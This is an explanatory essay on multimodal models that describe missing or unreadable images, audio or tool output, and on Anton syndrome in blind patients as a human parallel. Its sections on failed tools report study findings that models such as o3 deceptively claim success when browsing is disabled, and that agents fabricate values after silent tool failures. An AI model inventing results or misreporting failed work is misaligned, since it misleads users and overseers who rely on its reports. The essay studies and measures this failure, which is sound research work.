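Oamen and colleagues found a related effect with their blurred charts. GPT-5.2 mentioned that a label was unreadable 23 percent of the time when asked to describe the chart, but only 8 percent of the time when asked about that label specifically. A question about a label implies that the label is legible, and the model seems to have answered as if it were. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the problem more often when asked about the label (71 percent) than when describing the chart (59 percent). The description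 figures are a little unfair to the models, because a model can leave out a blurred label without inventing anything.

The tone of a prompt can also affect whether a model makes up details it can't see. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 synthetic pictures, each missing the detail the prompts asked about, such as a clock without hands. They gave three open models five increasingly forceful prompts, and human annotators judged whether each reply made something up. In one example, a model shown an access card with illegible text said under a neutral prompt that it couldn't read it. It invented details as the prompts became more insistent, and supplied a complete card number when told to follow a strict output format. When the prompt turned abusive, the model refused again, probably because developers train models to refuse hostile requests in general, and not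 because the card was illegible. Across all three models, invention did not rise steadily as the prompts became more forceful.

Models flag unanswerable questions far more often when asked whether a question can be answered than when asked to answer it. It is less certain whether they also recognize poor image quality when asked. He and Chen asked whether questions could be answered, which a model can judge without assessing sharpness or exposure. Oamen and colleagues asked about content, but never whether the image was legible. Models could probably say that a heavily blurred chart was blurred, but these experiments don't measure how often they do.

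### Silent audio and mismatched video

Models that take sound as input have a similar problem. *MECAT* (2025) compares what several models reported about speech in two clips that contained none. For one clip, MiMo-Audio described a man saying "Thank you" in a neutral tone, and Step-Audio-2-mini transcribed "Oh no, I'm sorry." Both correctly reported no speech in the other clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni were correct on both. Two clips are far too few to rank the models, but they show that a model can recognize the absence of speech in one clip and still report speech that isn't there in another.

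*HalluAudio* (2026), a much larger benchmark, reports similar failures. Given a recording with no intelligible speech, many models produced fluent transcripts, from everyday remarks to long passages on unrelated subjects. If such a model were used to take minutes of a meeting and the microphone was dead, it might produce plausible but made-up minutes.

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, adapted the three kinds of unsolvable question from Miyai and colleagues to sound, and found that models which do well on answerable questions often struggle with unanswerable ones. But *AQUA-Bench* shares a weakness with many image tests. As *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) points out, every item is multiple-choice and a model abstains by choosing "none of the above". Listing that option hints that the question may be unanswerable, and a voice assistant gets no such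 list. The format also can't show whether a model would invent a whole transcript.

*PROGRESSLM* (2026) describes a task in which a model is given a demonstration of an activity, then a separate observation, and has to estimate how far along the activity is. In some cases the observation doesn't belong to the demonstration, so no estimate makes sense. Several large models spotted a fair number of these mismatches when the demonstration consisted of pictures, but they did much worse when it was a written list of steps, and tended to invent a progress score. Prompting the models to reason before answering helped most of them considerably.

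This test also requires a comparison, in this case between an observation and a demonstration. Missing frames are a different problem, and tests of them seem to be rare. If a video is missing the two seconds in which a driver runs a red light, every remaining frame is intact, so a model could notice the gap only from a jump in the motion or from timestamps, if it receives any.

### Failed tools and incomplete files

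An AI agent is a model that works through a task using tools such as a web browser, a file reader or a database. A tool can fail openly, such as with a message that permission is denied, or silently, such as when a database returns the first hundred rows of a thousand with no sign that there are more.

Alongside its missing-chart test, OpenAI ran a test in which it disabled models' browsing tool or made it return error codes, then asked questions that required web browsing. The deception rate for o3 was 0.61, lower than its 0.87 on missing charts. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 0.11, about the same as on missing charts.

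o3 may have done better with broken tools because an error code is explicit evidence of a failure, whereas a model with a missing chart receives only the question. But OpenAI did not report results for disabled tools and error codes separately, and the two tests used different questions. Even so, 0.61 is a poor result for a test in which some of the failures came with an error code. The newer model's low rate is less surprising, since its training on such tasks rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

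*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a written notice matters. Agents reported a tool failure honestly when they were notified of it, and most of the invented values came from cases where the agent had to infer the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest replies by roughly a factor of ten. In the example of the failed X-ray upload, this suggests that an application could prevent many mirages by adding "the image did not arrive" to the user's question, if it detects the failure.

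When nothing signals a failure, whether the agent invents an answer appears to depend on its first look at the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses realistic faults, including permission errors, locked databases and truncated query results. It traces invented answers to what it calls silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data as soon as it sees it, without noticing a problem, before it has retried anything or drifted from its goal.

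It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent misreported a failure or chose the wrong tool. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by scripting the failure in advance. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent receives a fixed failed result and must report to the user under varying degrees of pressure. Because the result is fixed, anyone checking the report knows exactly what evidence the agent had.

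A truncated document is in some ways the closest parallel to the X-ray that loses a fracture in resizing. If an agent opens a contract and receives only the first nine of fourteen clauses, the text it has is clean and readable, and it may well say no when asked whether the contract contains a penalty for late payment. It could notice the cut if the text broke off mid-sentence or if a table of contents listed the missing clauses. Without either clue, it would have little sign that anything was missing, and a false "no" would look like a correct answer.

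## Why can models answer without the image?

A model can often answer a question about an image correctly without the image, because the wording of the question and general knowledge are enough. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How tall is the refrigerator?" Most refrigerators are about the same height, so a model that has learned the usual height will come close without the image.

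Tests also contain patterns unrelated to general knowledge. In VSI-Bench, a test about the layout of rooms in videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, another test, a model has to pick which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 questions that include one.

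Multiple-choice options can reveal even more about the answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a version of Gemma 4 answered every question correctly on a five-option task about volume without any images, because the options followed a fixed layout. On other tasks in the same study, removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 points.

Models can also answer many questions on widely used tests without the image. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of each question and sampled eight answers. They were right 66.7 percent of the time on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2 percent of the time on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects. Test designers can write questions that are hard to answer this way. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1 and 9 percent without the image.

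Brown and colleagues tested whether models that answer without the image rely on knowledge or on patterns in the test. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and answers, then scored it on the rest. Training raised its score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7, so models seem to answer that test without the image mostly by using patterns in the questions. Training hardly changed the score on MMMU, yet GPT-4o can answer 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions there without the image. Models seem to answer those mostly from what they already know.

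A model that learns those regularities can appear to be learning to see. Brown and colleagues also trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

### The mirage-score

Asadi and colleagues measure how much of a model's performance survives without images:

mirage-score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

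The mirage-score is a model's accuracy without images as a percentage of its accuracy with them. A model that gets 80 percent of questions right with images and 60 percent without them has a mirage-score of 75 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average mirage-scores between 70 and 80 percent across six benchmarks, three of them medical. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with those on the medical benchmarks towards the top.

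The mirage-score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions when it has no image will get about 50 percent right. If it gets 75 percent right with the image, its mirage-score is 67 percent, even though it learned nothing from the text. In this experiment, all the questions from VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, were yes/no questions.

Some of the counts in *Mirage* also give much lower ratios. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32 percent) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. With images it scored 68.8 percent, so its mirage-score there would be 47 percent. Asadi and colleagues state that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy that images added, but here the images added 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

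In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 4,751 questions with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The averages differ greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material | Correct without the image | Correct with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 9% | 84% |
| DocVQA | Documents | 12% | 89% |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 34% | 88% |
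| VQA-RAD | Chest X-rays | 31% | 67% |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA | Expert medical questions | 41% | 43% |

These figures are rough because GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79 percent of the questions without images, so its share of each average is based on the few it answered, and because a limit on reply length cut some answers short. The contrast between documents and medicine is still far too large for these problems to explain. Nobody can guess the total on an invoice, but a medical question often gives the patient's age and symptoms, which already suggest a diagnosis.

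The images in MedXpertQA added only about one point here, but they added 40 points for Gemini 3 Pro in Asadi and colleagues' counts. How much the images in a benchmark matter therefore depends partly on the model, since a weak model, or one given little time, gets little from an image that a better one can use.

### A radiology model with no access to X-rays

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with about 696,000 questions on 160,000 studies. Pal and colleagues reported that Google's medical model MedGemma got 83.84 percent right on a sample of 200 cases, while three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, got 65.66, 69.70 and 77.27 percent. They called this the first time an AI had consistently exceeded expert readers of chest X-rays.

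Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model that is tiny by current standards at 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the residents' average by more than 10 percent. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

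Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. It more probably learned patterns in how the questions were written. Pal and colleagues had GPT-4o write each question and its four options from the radiologist's report, without the image. A language model that writes hundreds of thousands of questions will repeat certain patterns, perhaps in how it words true findings or chooses false ones. Radiologists reviewed samples, and one quality rule was that an internet search shouldn't be enough to answer a question, but that rule wouldn't exclude patterns that show up only across thousands of questions. Nobody has identified exactly which cues Qwen2.5-3B used.

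The comparison with the residents is unfair, since the model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and it would be useless to a patient. Still, it outscored doctors without access to the X-rays, so outscoring doctors on this test is not evidence that a model can read X-rays. MedGemma may well be able to read them, but its score can't establish that.

### B-Clean

An obvious remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues call their version B-Clean. They give every model under comparison the whole benchmark without images, remove each question that at least one model answered correctly, and test all the models on the remaining questions with images. They can also train a text-only model to find further questions with patterns that give away the answer.

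They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, leaving out the optional step.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

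The method removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but the text did not give away the answers to all of those questions, because B-Clean also removes lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − (4/5)³ = 49 percent of questions. With four options, the figure is 58 percent. Ahmed and colleagues made the same calculation for their five models and found that pure guessing would lead to 70 percent of the multiple-choice questions being flagged. The actual figure was lower, at 61 percent, presumably because the models often make the same mistakes and sometimes decline to answer.

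The surviving questions are also an unusual selection, because B-Clean keeps a question only if every model's blind answer was wrong. A model that repeats its blind answers when it gets the images will therefore get every question wrong, so scores can fall below chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the remaining MicroVQA questions, where random choice among five options would give 20 percent. The low scores may mean that the models often repeat their blind answers, or that the remaining images are very hard to interpret.

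Asadi and colleagues stress that the models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, but only about five questions separate them on the reduced MMMU-Pro and about ten on the reduced MedXpertQA. GPT-5.1 also lost the eight-point lead it held on the full MMMU-Pro, which is more convincing than the changes in rank.

A useful check on a filter would be to compare it with removing the same number of questions at random. Brown and colleagues did this for their own filters. When they removed 54 percent of VSI-Bench by targeting questions with predictable answers, the advantage their trained video model gained from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left it at 12.4. On MMMU, a similar method did no better than random removal.

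Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean can't guarantee a clean test, and that its scores apply only to the models used in the filtering. A newer model might answer many of the remaining questions without the images. MMMU-Pro, for example, is a filtered version of MMMU. Its makers removed questions that text-only models could answer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 858 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions right without images.

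Filtering also changes only the test, so it doesn't help the patient whose X-ray fails to upload. It may also miss part of the problem. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from cues in the text and others from a spurious image that the model forms internally. If so, removing the textual cues would leave the spurious images in place.

### What the training loss leaves open

The usual way of training a vision-language model may explain why models keep answering without the image. The model receives an image and a question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so it is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

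Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. Let V be the image, Q the question and A the answer. The model that uses the image can bring its average loss down to H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the image and the question are known. The model that ignores it can get no lower than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains once the question is known. Their first proposition is that the two losses differ by

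H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Take a yes/no question whose wording makes "yes" 90 percent likely, and suppose the image settles the matter. A model that reads the image perfectly gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and has a loss of zero. A model that ignores the image does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. When the answer is "yes", its loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and when the answer is "no", it is −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits. On average that comes to

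0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits

If a question's wording makes "yes" 90 percent likely, reading the image perfectly lowers the expected loss by 0.47 bits. The gain would be a full bit if the wording left the answer at 50–50, and 0.08 bits if it made "yes" 99 percent likely. The loss is also averaged over all the training questions. If only one question in ten is like the 90 percent example and the text alone determines the answers to the other nine, ignoring every image raises the average loss by just 0.047 bits.

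If the true answer probabilities are p and a model predicts r, its expected loss is H(p) + KL(p‖r), where the KL term measures how far r is from p. That term is never negative and is zero only when r equals p. So the best model of each type outputs the true probabilities given its inputs, and subtracting one model's loss from the other's gives the result. The proof assumes each model is flexible enough to represent those probabilities.

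The proposition shows that when the text nearly determines the answers, a model could ignore images entirely and still come close to the lowest possible loss. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that training produces such a model. Whenever the image adds information, reaching the lowest loss still requires using it. They hypothesize that training might stop short of that because the language model, which has already learned from vast amounts of text, predicts answers so well from the start that little error remains for the visual part to learn from.

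That hypothesis can't be true in every case. In the paper's own comparison, five models scored 12 percent on documents without the images and 89 percent with them, so these models do use images when the text isn't enough.

A model that uses every image it gets can still produce mirages. The second proposition addresses this case in the standard setup, where every training example comes with an image that fits the question. The training loss is an average over those examples, so it doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is missing or wrong. If two models respond identically to every valid X-ray, but one asks for a missing X-ray while the other reports a rib fracture, their training loss is the same. This much is proved, given the premise about the training data.

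A network still has to output something when the image is missing, and here Ahmed and colleagues make an assumption. They suppose that the model behaves as if it averaged its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to each image v, given the question q. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the result is close to the answer for that kind of image. A question about a fracture would then get the answer for a typical fracture X-ray. Because published scans mostly show disease, the scans a model invents would mostly show disease too.

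The idea that a model samples from an average over many plausible images fits the range of diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro gave for the same nonexistent scan. But a model that had only learned which diagnoses often follow which questions would produce a similar range without representing any image. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the model.

The premise about training data doesn't hold for every current model either. OpenAI, for instance, trained gpt-5-thinking on questions with missing images. The text that language models first learn from probably also includes many exam questions that have lost their figures but kept their answers. If so, some of the training teaches the model to answer without the image, rather than leaving its response open.

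Ahmed and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on valid images only. Its accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0 to 56.2 percent, but its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7 to 96.4 percent. An AI judge counted a reply as a mirage unless it acknowledged the problem or described what a wrong image really showed. A comparison with human labels showed that this judge overcounts mirages. Even so, the model got much worse at noticing, or at least mentioning, bad images.

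This is expected if the loss does not distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones, but part of the effect may come from the style of the answers. The correct answers in the training data were typically about three tokens long, too short to include a remark about the image. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9 percent without any training.

### Why accuracy says little about noticing

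Neither a correct answer nor the reasoning that comes with it shows that the model used an image. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no image described one that would justify their answer, and rarely mentioned the shortcut they had presumably used. The descriptions looked no different from those written with a real image.

Even when a model correctly refuses to answer, it may not have checked the image, because it could have learned to decline questions that sound unanswerable. He and Chen trained a text-only probe that distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones on the benchmark from Miyai and colleagues and on two parts of another benchmark, TUBench. On those two parts, it would rank a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one about 84 percent of the time.

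A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't show that the model failed to detect that the image was missing. For most of the benchmarks behind the mirage-scores, the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that did detect this had little choice but to pick a letter, and might well have picked the wrong one.

The format of the question seems to matter a lot. Without images, the five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested said that the image was missing on 43 percent of the DocVQA questions, which are almost all open-ended, but on almost none of the multiple-choice questions in MicroVQA. How much the models needed the image doesn't seem to explain the difference, since among the multiple-choice benchmarks it had almost no relationship to how often they answered without one. A list of options appears to be enough to get an answer, whether or not the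 model has detected that the image is missing.

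## Why do some blind patients say that they can see?

People also sometimes describe things they can't see. In Anton syndrome, a patient who has gone blind from brain damage denies the blindness or is unaware of it. Many of these patients confabulate, saying false things without intending to deceive, such as describing an object that isn't there. The syndrome is a form of anosognosia, unawareness of one's own neurological deficit. Neurologists have proposed several explanations but disagree about where the failure lies, much as researchers do about models that describe missing images.

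### The man who saw a white coat

*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa et al., 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who had already had three strokes. A scan showed old damage at the back of the left half of his brain and a new bleed at the back of the right half. This meant that both occipital lobes, which process signals from the eyes, were now damaged. His pupils still reacted to light, but he didn't blink at threatening movements and could recognize objects only by touch. Doctors call this cortical blindness because the damage is in the brain, not the eyes.

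He got worse the next day, and surgeons removed part of the clot. On the fifth day he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and he said he could see. When doctors showed him a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. Another time he misnamed a watch, and when someone corrected him, he insisted he was right. About a month after the stroke he could identify objects held close to his face, and by then he acknowledged that his sight was poor.

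Ferreira and colleagues had no formal tests of the patient's thinking and no structured screening for delirium, so confusion after the operation may explain some of what he said. He knew the month and which hospital he was in, which makes that less likely, but attention can fluctuate a lot in the days after brain surgery.

Other patients behave in similar ways. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects and gave a quick, wrong answer about her doctor's tie. She denied any trouble with her sight but accepted help with her meals. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić, Sinanović and colleagues, 2014) describes a man who asked for a door to be opened when it was already wide open.

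Anton syndrome is rare. *Insights into Anton Syndrome* (Atallah, Badary and colleagues, 2024) found 72 cases in 64 studies. The reports seem to use the label loosely, because only 90 percent of the cases included unawareness of blindness, which is supposed to define the syndrome. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* (Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues, 2021) notes that most people with cortical blindness know they are blind. Loss of visual input therefore can't explain the unawareness by itself.

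One man's history makes the same point. Yew, Abdul Halim and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, treated a 57-year-old who had two strokes five years apart, each affecting both occipital lobes. The first left him able to perceive only light, and he didn't deny it. He recovered well enough to read and watch television. After the second he could still detect a moving hand, so he had slightly more vision than after the first, but this time he claimed that he could see. He couldn't name the objects that doctors showed him, and he blamed a weak body for his need for support when walking. A week later he no longer denied the problem, although his measured vision had not changed. (Doctors may have asked about his awareness less carefully the first time.)

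### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

Researchers have done most of their experiments on anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which patients deny that one side of the body is paralysed. This condition is more common, which makes it much easier to study. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, gives a rate of 10 to 18 percent among people with one-sided weakness after a recent stroke. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* reports that in severe cases, patients claim to have made movements that never happened.

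The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914 for two such patients. He excluded people with dementia, so the term described something more specific than general mental decline. Gainotti (2026) notes in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* that a patient with several disabilities may be unaware of one and fully aware of the others.

Many of these patients also have neglect, a tendency to ignore one side of space, usually the left. Neglect may make them more likely to be unaware of their weakness, because a patient who never attends to the left arm might not notice that it doesn't move. But neglect doesn't account for the unawareness, since patients in studies cited by Gainotti still denied the weakness after the examiner brought the arm into view on the right.

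### Denial as protection

In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that patients deny an illness to protect themselves. They described denial as social behaviour by which a patient "adapts to the stress of his disability." They thought everyone has some motive to deny illness, and that brain damage changes how people express it. To test the idea, they asked relatives what the patients had been like before they fell ill. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* recounts that patients with anosognosia had more often coped with earlier troubles by denying them. But these descriptions were given after the stroke, and the patients' current behaviour may have influenced what the relatives remembered.

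Patients deny paralysis more often when the damage is on the right side of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body. If denial protected people from distress, we would expect them to deny whatever upset them most, wherever the damage was. Left-sided damage often impairs language, so doctors may miss some cases, but studies that put one half of the brain to sleep with a barbiturate suggest that the difference between the sides is real. Weinstein himself later accepted that motivation alone could not explain it, according to Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*. They also cite a study that found depression equally often in patients with and without anosognosia, which would be unexpected if denial kept distress away.

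Emotion may still help to maintain the unawareness. Gainotti describes a man who became more aware of his paralysis by watching videos of himself, and who found this so distressing that he tried to avoid further sessions. That fits the idea that some patients avoid bad news, but anyone might be upset to learn that they are paralysed, whatever had kept them from knowing.

Motivated denial requires a patient to register the blindness at some level and then push that knowledge away, so it would be the human counterpart of suppressed reporting in a model. The other explanations allow that the patient may never have registered the blindness.

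### Visual areas cut off from language

Gabriel Anton, the Austrian neuropsychiatrist after whom the syndrome is named, suggested that damage could disconnect the visual areas of the brain from the areas that produce speech. The patient would then make something up in place of the missing visual information. Norman Geschwind developed a related idea in the 1960s. In most people the left half of the brain controls speech. If a stroke cuts the left half off from the systems on the right that monitor the senses, it receives no information about the loss, and the patient tends to deny it.

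This explains confabulation fairly well. It also implies that patients should seem unaware of their blindness only when they speak. A patient who says "I can see" should still act like someone who knows they are blind, and could reveal this knowledge by pointing or by choosing a safer task.

Patients who deny their blindness often act as if they can see. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues describe JC, a 39-year-old man who stumbled around his house after going blind and told his wife, "you have a mess here." He kept asking for his truck keys so that he could drive out for beer. Similarly, some patients who deny paralysis choose two-handed tasks over one-handed ones. A broken link to speech can't explain this behavior, although it may explain why some patients confabulate so fluently.

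### A monitor that misses the loss

When someone decides to lift an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like. A process called a comparator checks this prediction against signals from the arm. If the arm stays still, the mismatch shows that something is wrong.

The American neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that some patients who deny their paralysis never form the intention to move the paralysed arm. Without that intention, they don't expect the arm to move, so there is "no discord that leads to discovery". This implies that they aren't really trying when a doctor asks them to move. The proposal is harder to reconcile with patients who insist that they have just moved, because they seem to have expected a movement.

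Berti and Pia (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, present evidence for a different version. They mapped the brain damage of patients who claimed that they could move paralysed limbs, and found that denial was associated with damage to areas that program movements. They concluded that the brain may monitor a function with the same network that carries it out. If some of the planning areas survive, the patient may still plan a movement and mistake the plan for the movement itself. This would also explain why patients can be unaware of one deficit but aware of another, since damage to one network would leave the monitoring of other functions intact.

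The idea is hard to apply to blindness. If the brain monitored sight only in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, everyone who lost that area should be unaware of being blind, but most of them know they are blind. A neighbouring visual area could do the monitoring instead. Seeing also involves no command like the one to lift an arm, so the prediction has to come from somewhere else.

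*When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that to notice a loss of vision, people have to form an expectation of what normal sight is like, compare it with their current visual input, and revise the belief that their vision is fine. On this account, if any of these steps fails, they go on believing that their vision is fine, which the paper sums up as "no news is good news". The account draws on the neurologist David Levine's earlier argument that people don't sense a missing sensation directly and have to infer its absence.

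The best support for this account is that people often fail to notice partial blindness. Between 19 and 88 percent of patients who lose half of their visual field are unaware of the loss, depending on the study and on how soon researchers tested them. In a study of 153 people with macular degeneration, which destroys central vision, 56 percent were unaware of their blind areas, some of which spanned 30 degrees. Another patient, who had lost all colour vision, thought that the lighting was poor. He had no trouble eating food that looked grey, because "You just know what color your food is." He didn't recognise the loss because he already knew what colour things were, much as prior knowledge lets a model answer a question about an image it never received.

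Michel and colleagues predict that a partial loss is easier to notice than a complete one, because the surviving vision helps a patient form an expectation that the damaged part fails to meet. Several patients became aware of their blindness only as their sight began to return, and the man who saw a white coat may be another. But the man with two strokes stopped denying his blindness with no measured improvement in his sight. Comparisons between patients also seem to contradict the prediction, since most people with cortical blindness know they are blind, while in several studies more than half of those who had lost half the visual field were unaware of the loss. However, the two groups differ in other ways. People who have lost half the field can turn their heads to make up for the loss, and they usually accept it once a test reveals it.

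Another weakness of the account is that it can fit almost any patient, because any of its three steps can fail. It therefore needs independent evidence of which step failed in each case.

### Mental images taken for sight

Some patients may have visual experiences that don't come from their eyes. *Imagery without perception* (Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak, 1995) describes a woman who denied that she was blind after strokes had destroyed almost all of her primary visual cortex. The researchers could often trace what she claimed to see to something she had heard or touched, which she had apparently turned into a mental picture. She could also answer questions about the shapes of letters and the colours of objects, so she could still form mental images.

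According to Michel and colleagues, the doctors held up a comb and the patient described a small exercise book. The examiner asked whether the book might come from memory. "I do see that there is an exercise book", the patient replied. Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that she confused mental images with perceptions. If they are right, a patient's descriptions should depend on what the patient hears and touches, and a patient who couldn't form mental images shouldn't make this mistake.

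*Cortical blindness and visual imagery* (1995) reports tests of three cortically blind patients and concludes that people can picture things from memory without the primary visual cortex. Goldenberg and colleagues were more cautious, because their patient still had a few small islands of that cortex and might have needed them to form images.

The larger problem for the imagery account is that many patients with Anton syndrome don't describe any images. When one man couldn't say how many fingers his doctor was holding up, the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well. "I can see well!!!" he answered. Nothing he said suggests that he was looking at imaginary fingers. If the account were right, patients who become aware of their blindness should also report that the images stopped, or that they now recognize them as imaginary, but Michel and colleagues found no specific reports of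 this.

The spurious internal images that Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect behind some mirages would be a similar mistake in a model.

### Two failures together

Vivid mental imagery alone doesn't explain why a blind patient still believes they can see after walking into a wall. Martin Davies and Max Coltheart, who study delusions, argue that two things have to go wrong. The first gives the patient a false belief or leaves an old belief unchallenged. The second stops the patient from rejecting that belief despite growing evidence against it. The neurologist Patrik Vuilleumier similarly distinguishes between appreciating a deficit, forming a belief about it and checking that belief. A patient whose experience is odd or missing should soon realize that they are blind if they can still check their beliefs properly.

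This would explain why most cortically blind people know that they are blind. It also implies that patients with Anton syndrome should have some problem beyond the damage that blinded them. Besides the damage to both occipital lobes, JC had large injuries to the right frontal and parietal lobes, and he was very poor at recognizing his own errors. He also believed that he was dead, a delusion called Cotard syndrome. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues propose that the frontal and parietal damage impaired his ability to assess his own mind, and that this contributed to both false beliefs.

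JC's response to treatment complicates that proposal. An antipsychotic drug and a mood stabilizer relieved his other symptoms, but he kept denying his blindness. If one faulty check had sustained both beliefs, restoring it should have ended both. Perhaps the drugs removed whatever had made him feel dead without fixing the faulty check. One patient can't settle the matter, especially since he was too agitated for formal tests and also had bleeding inside both eyes.

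Studies of many patients give some support to the idea of a second problem, but their findings differ on what it is. Monai, Pini and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, compared brain damage in Anton syndrome with damage in people who deny their own paralysis. Anton syndrome involved damage to both occipital lobes and disconnection of frontal and parietal regions that control attention. The patients who denied paralysis had damage to movement areas and some of the same frontal and parietal disconnection.

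*Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues, 2023) analysed 267 areas of brain damage that had caused blindness or weakness, in patients who were aware of their condition and patients who were not. Comparing the two groups can separate the causes of the condition from the causes of being unaware of it. Unawareness of blindness and unawareness of weakness shared a network centred on the hippocampus and the precuneus, which are involved in memory. Perhaps the unaware patients can't remember what normal sight or movement was like, or can't retain the evidence that they have lost it.

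Both teams inferred these connections from the brains of healthy people rather than measuring them in the patients, so the difference between attention and memory may partly reflect their methods. There may also be more than one extra problem. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, a study of 174 people with strokes on the right side of the brain, unawareness of paralysis depended on three systems, which deal with planning movements, emotion and attention.

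Selective unawareness is harder for a two-factor account to explain. A patient who has lost the ability to check beliefs should be wrong about many things, but some patients deny their paralysis while discussing their back pain sensibly. A defender can reply that patients don't need to check their beliefs about back pain because it hurts. That seems reasonable, but it wouldn't explain why a patient with two painless deficits would know about only one.

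### Blindsight and Charles Bonnet syndrome

People with blindsight make the opposite mistake from patients with Anton syndrome. They have damage to the primary visual cortex and deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, but they still respond to things there. When asked to guess where a light appeared, they may do much better than chance.

A person who says "I saw nothing" may have had a faint impression that they wouldn't call seeing. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) examines G.Y., a patient who had lost half of his visual field 31 years earlier. His ability to tell stimuli apart in the blind half rose and fell with his awareness of them, so at least some of his performance came with some conscious experience.

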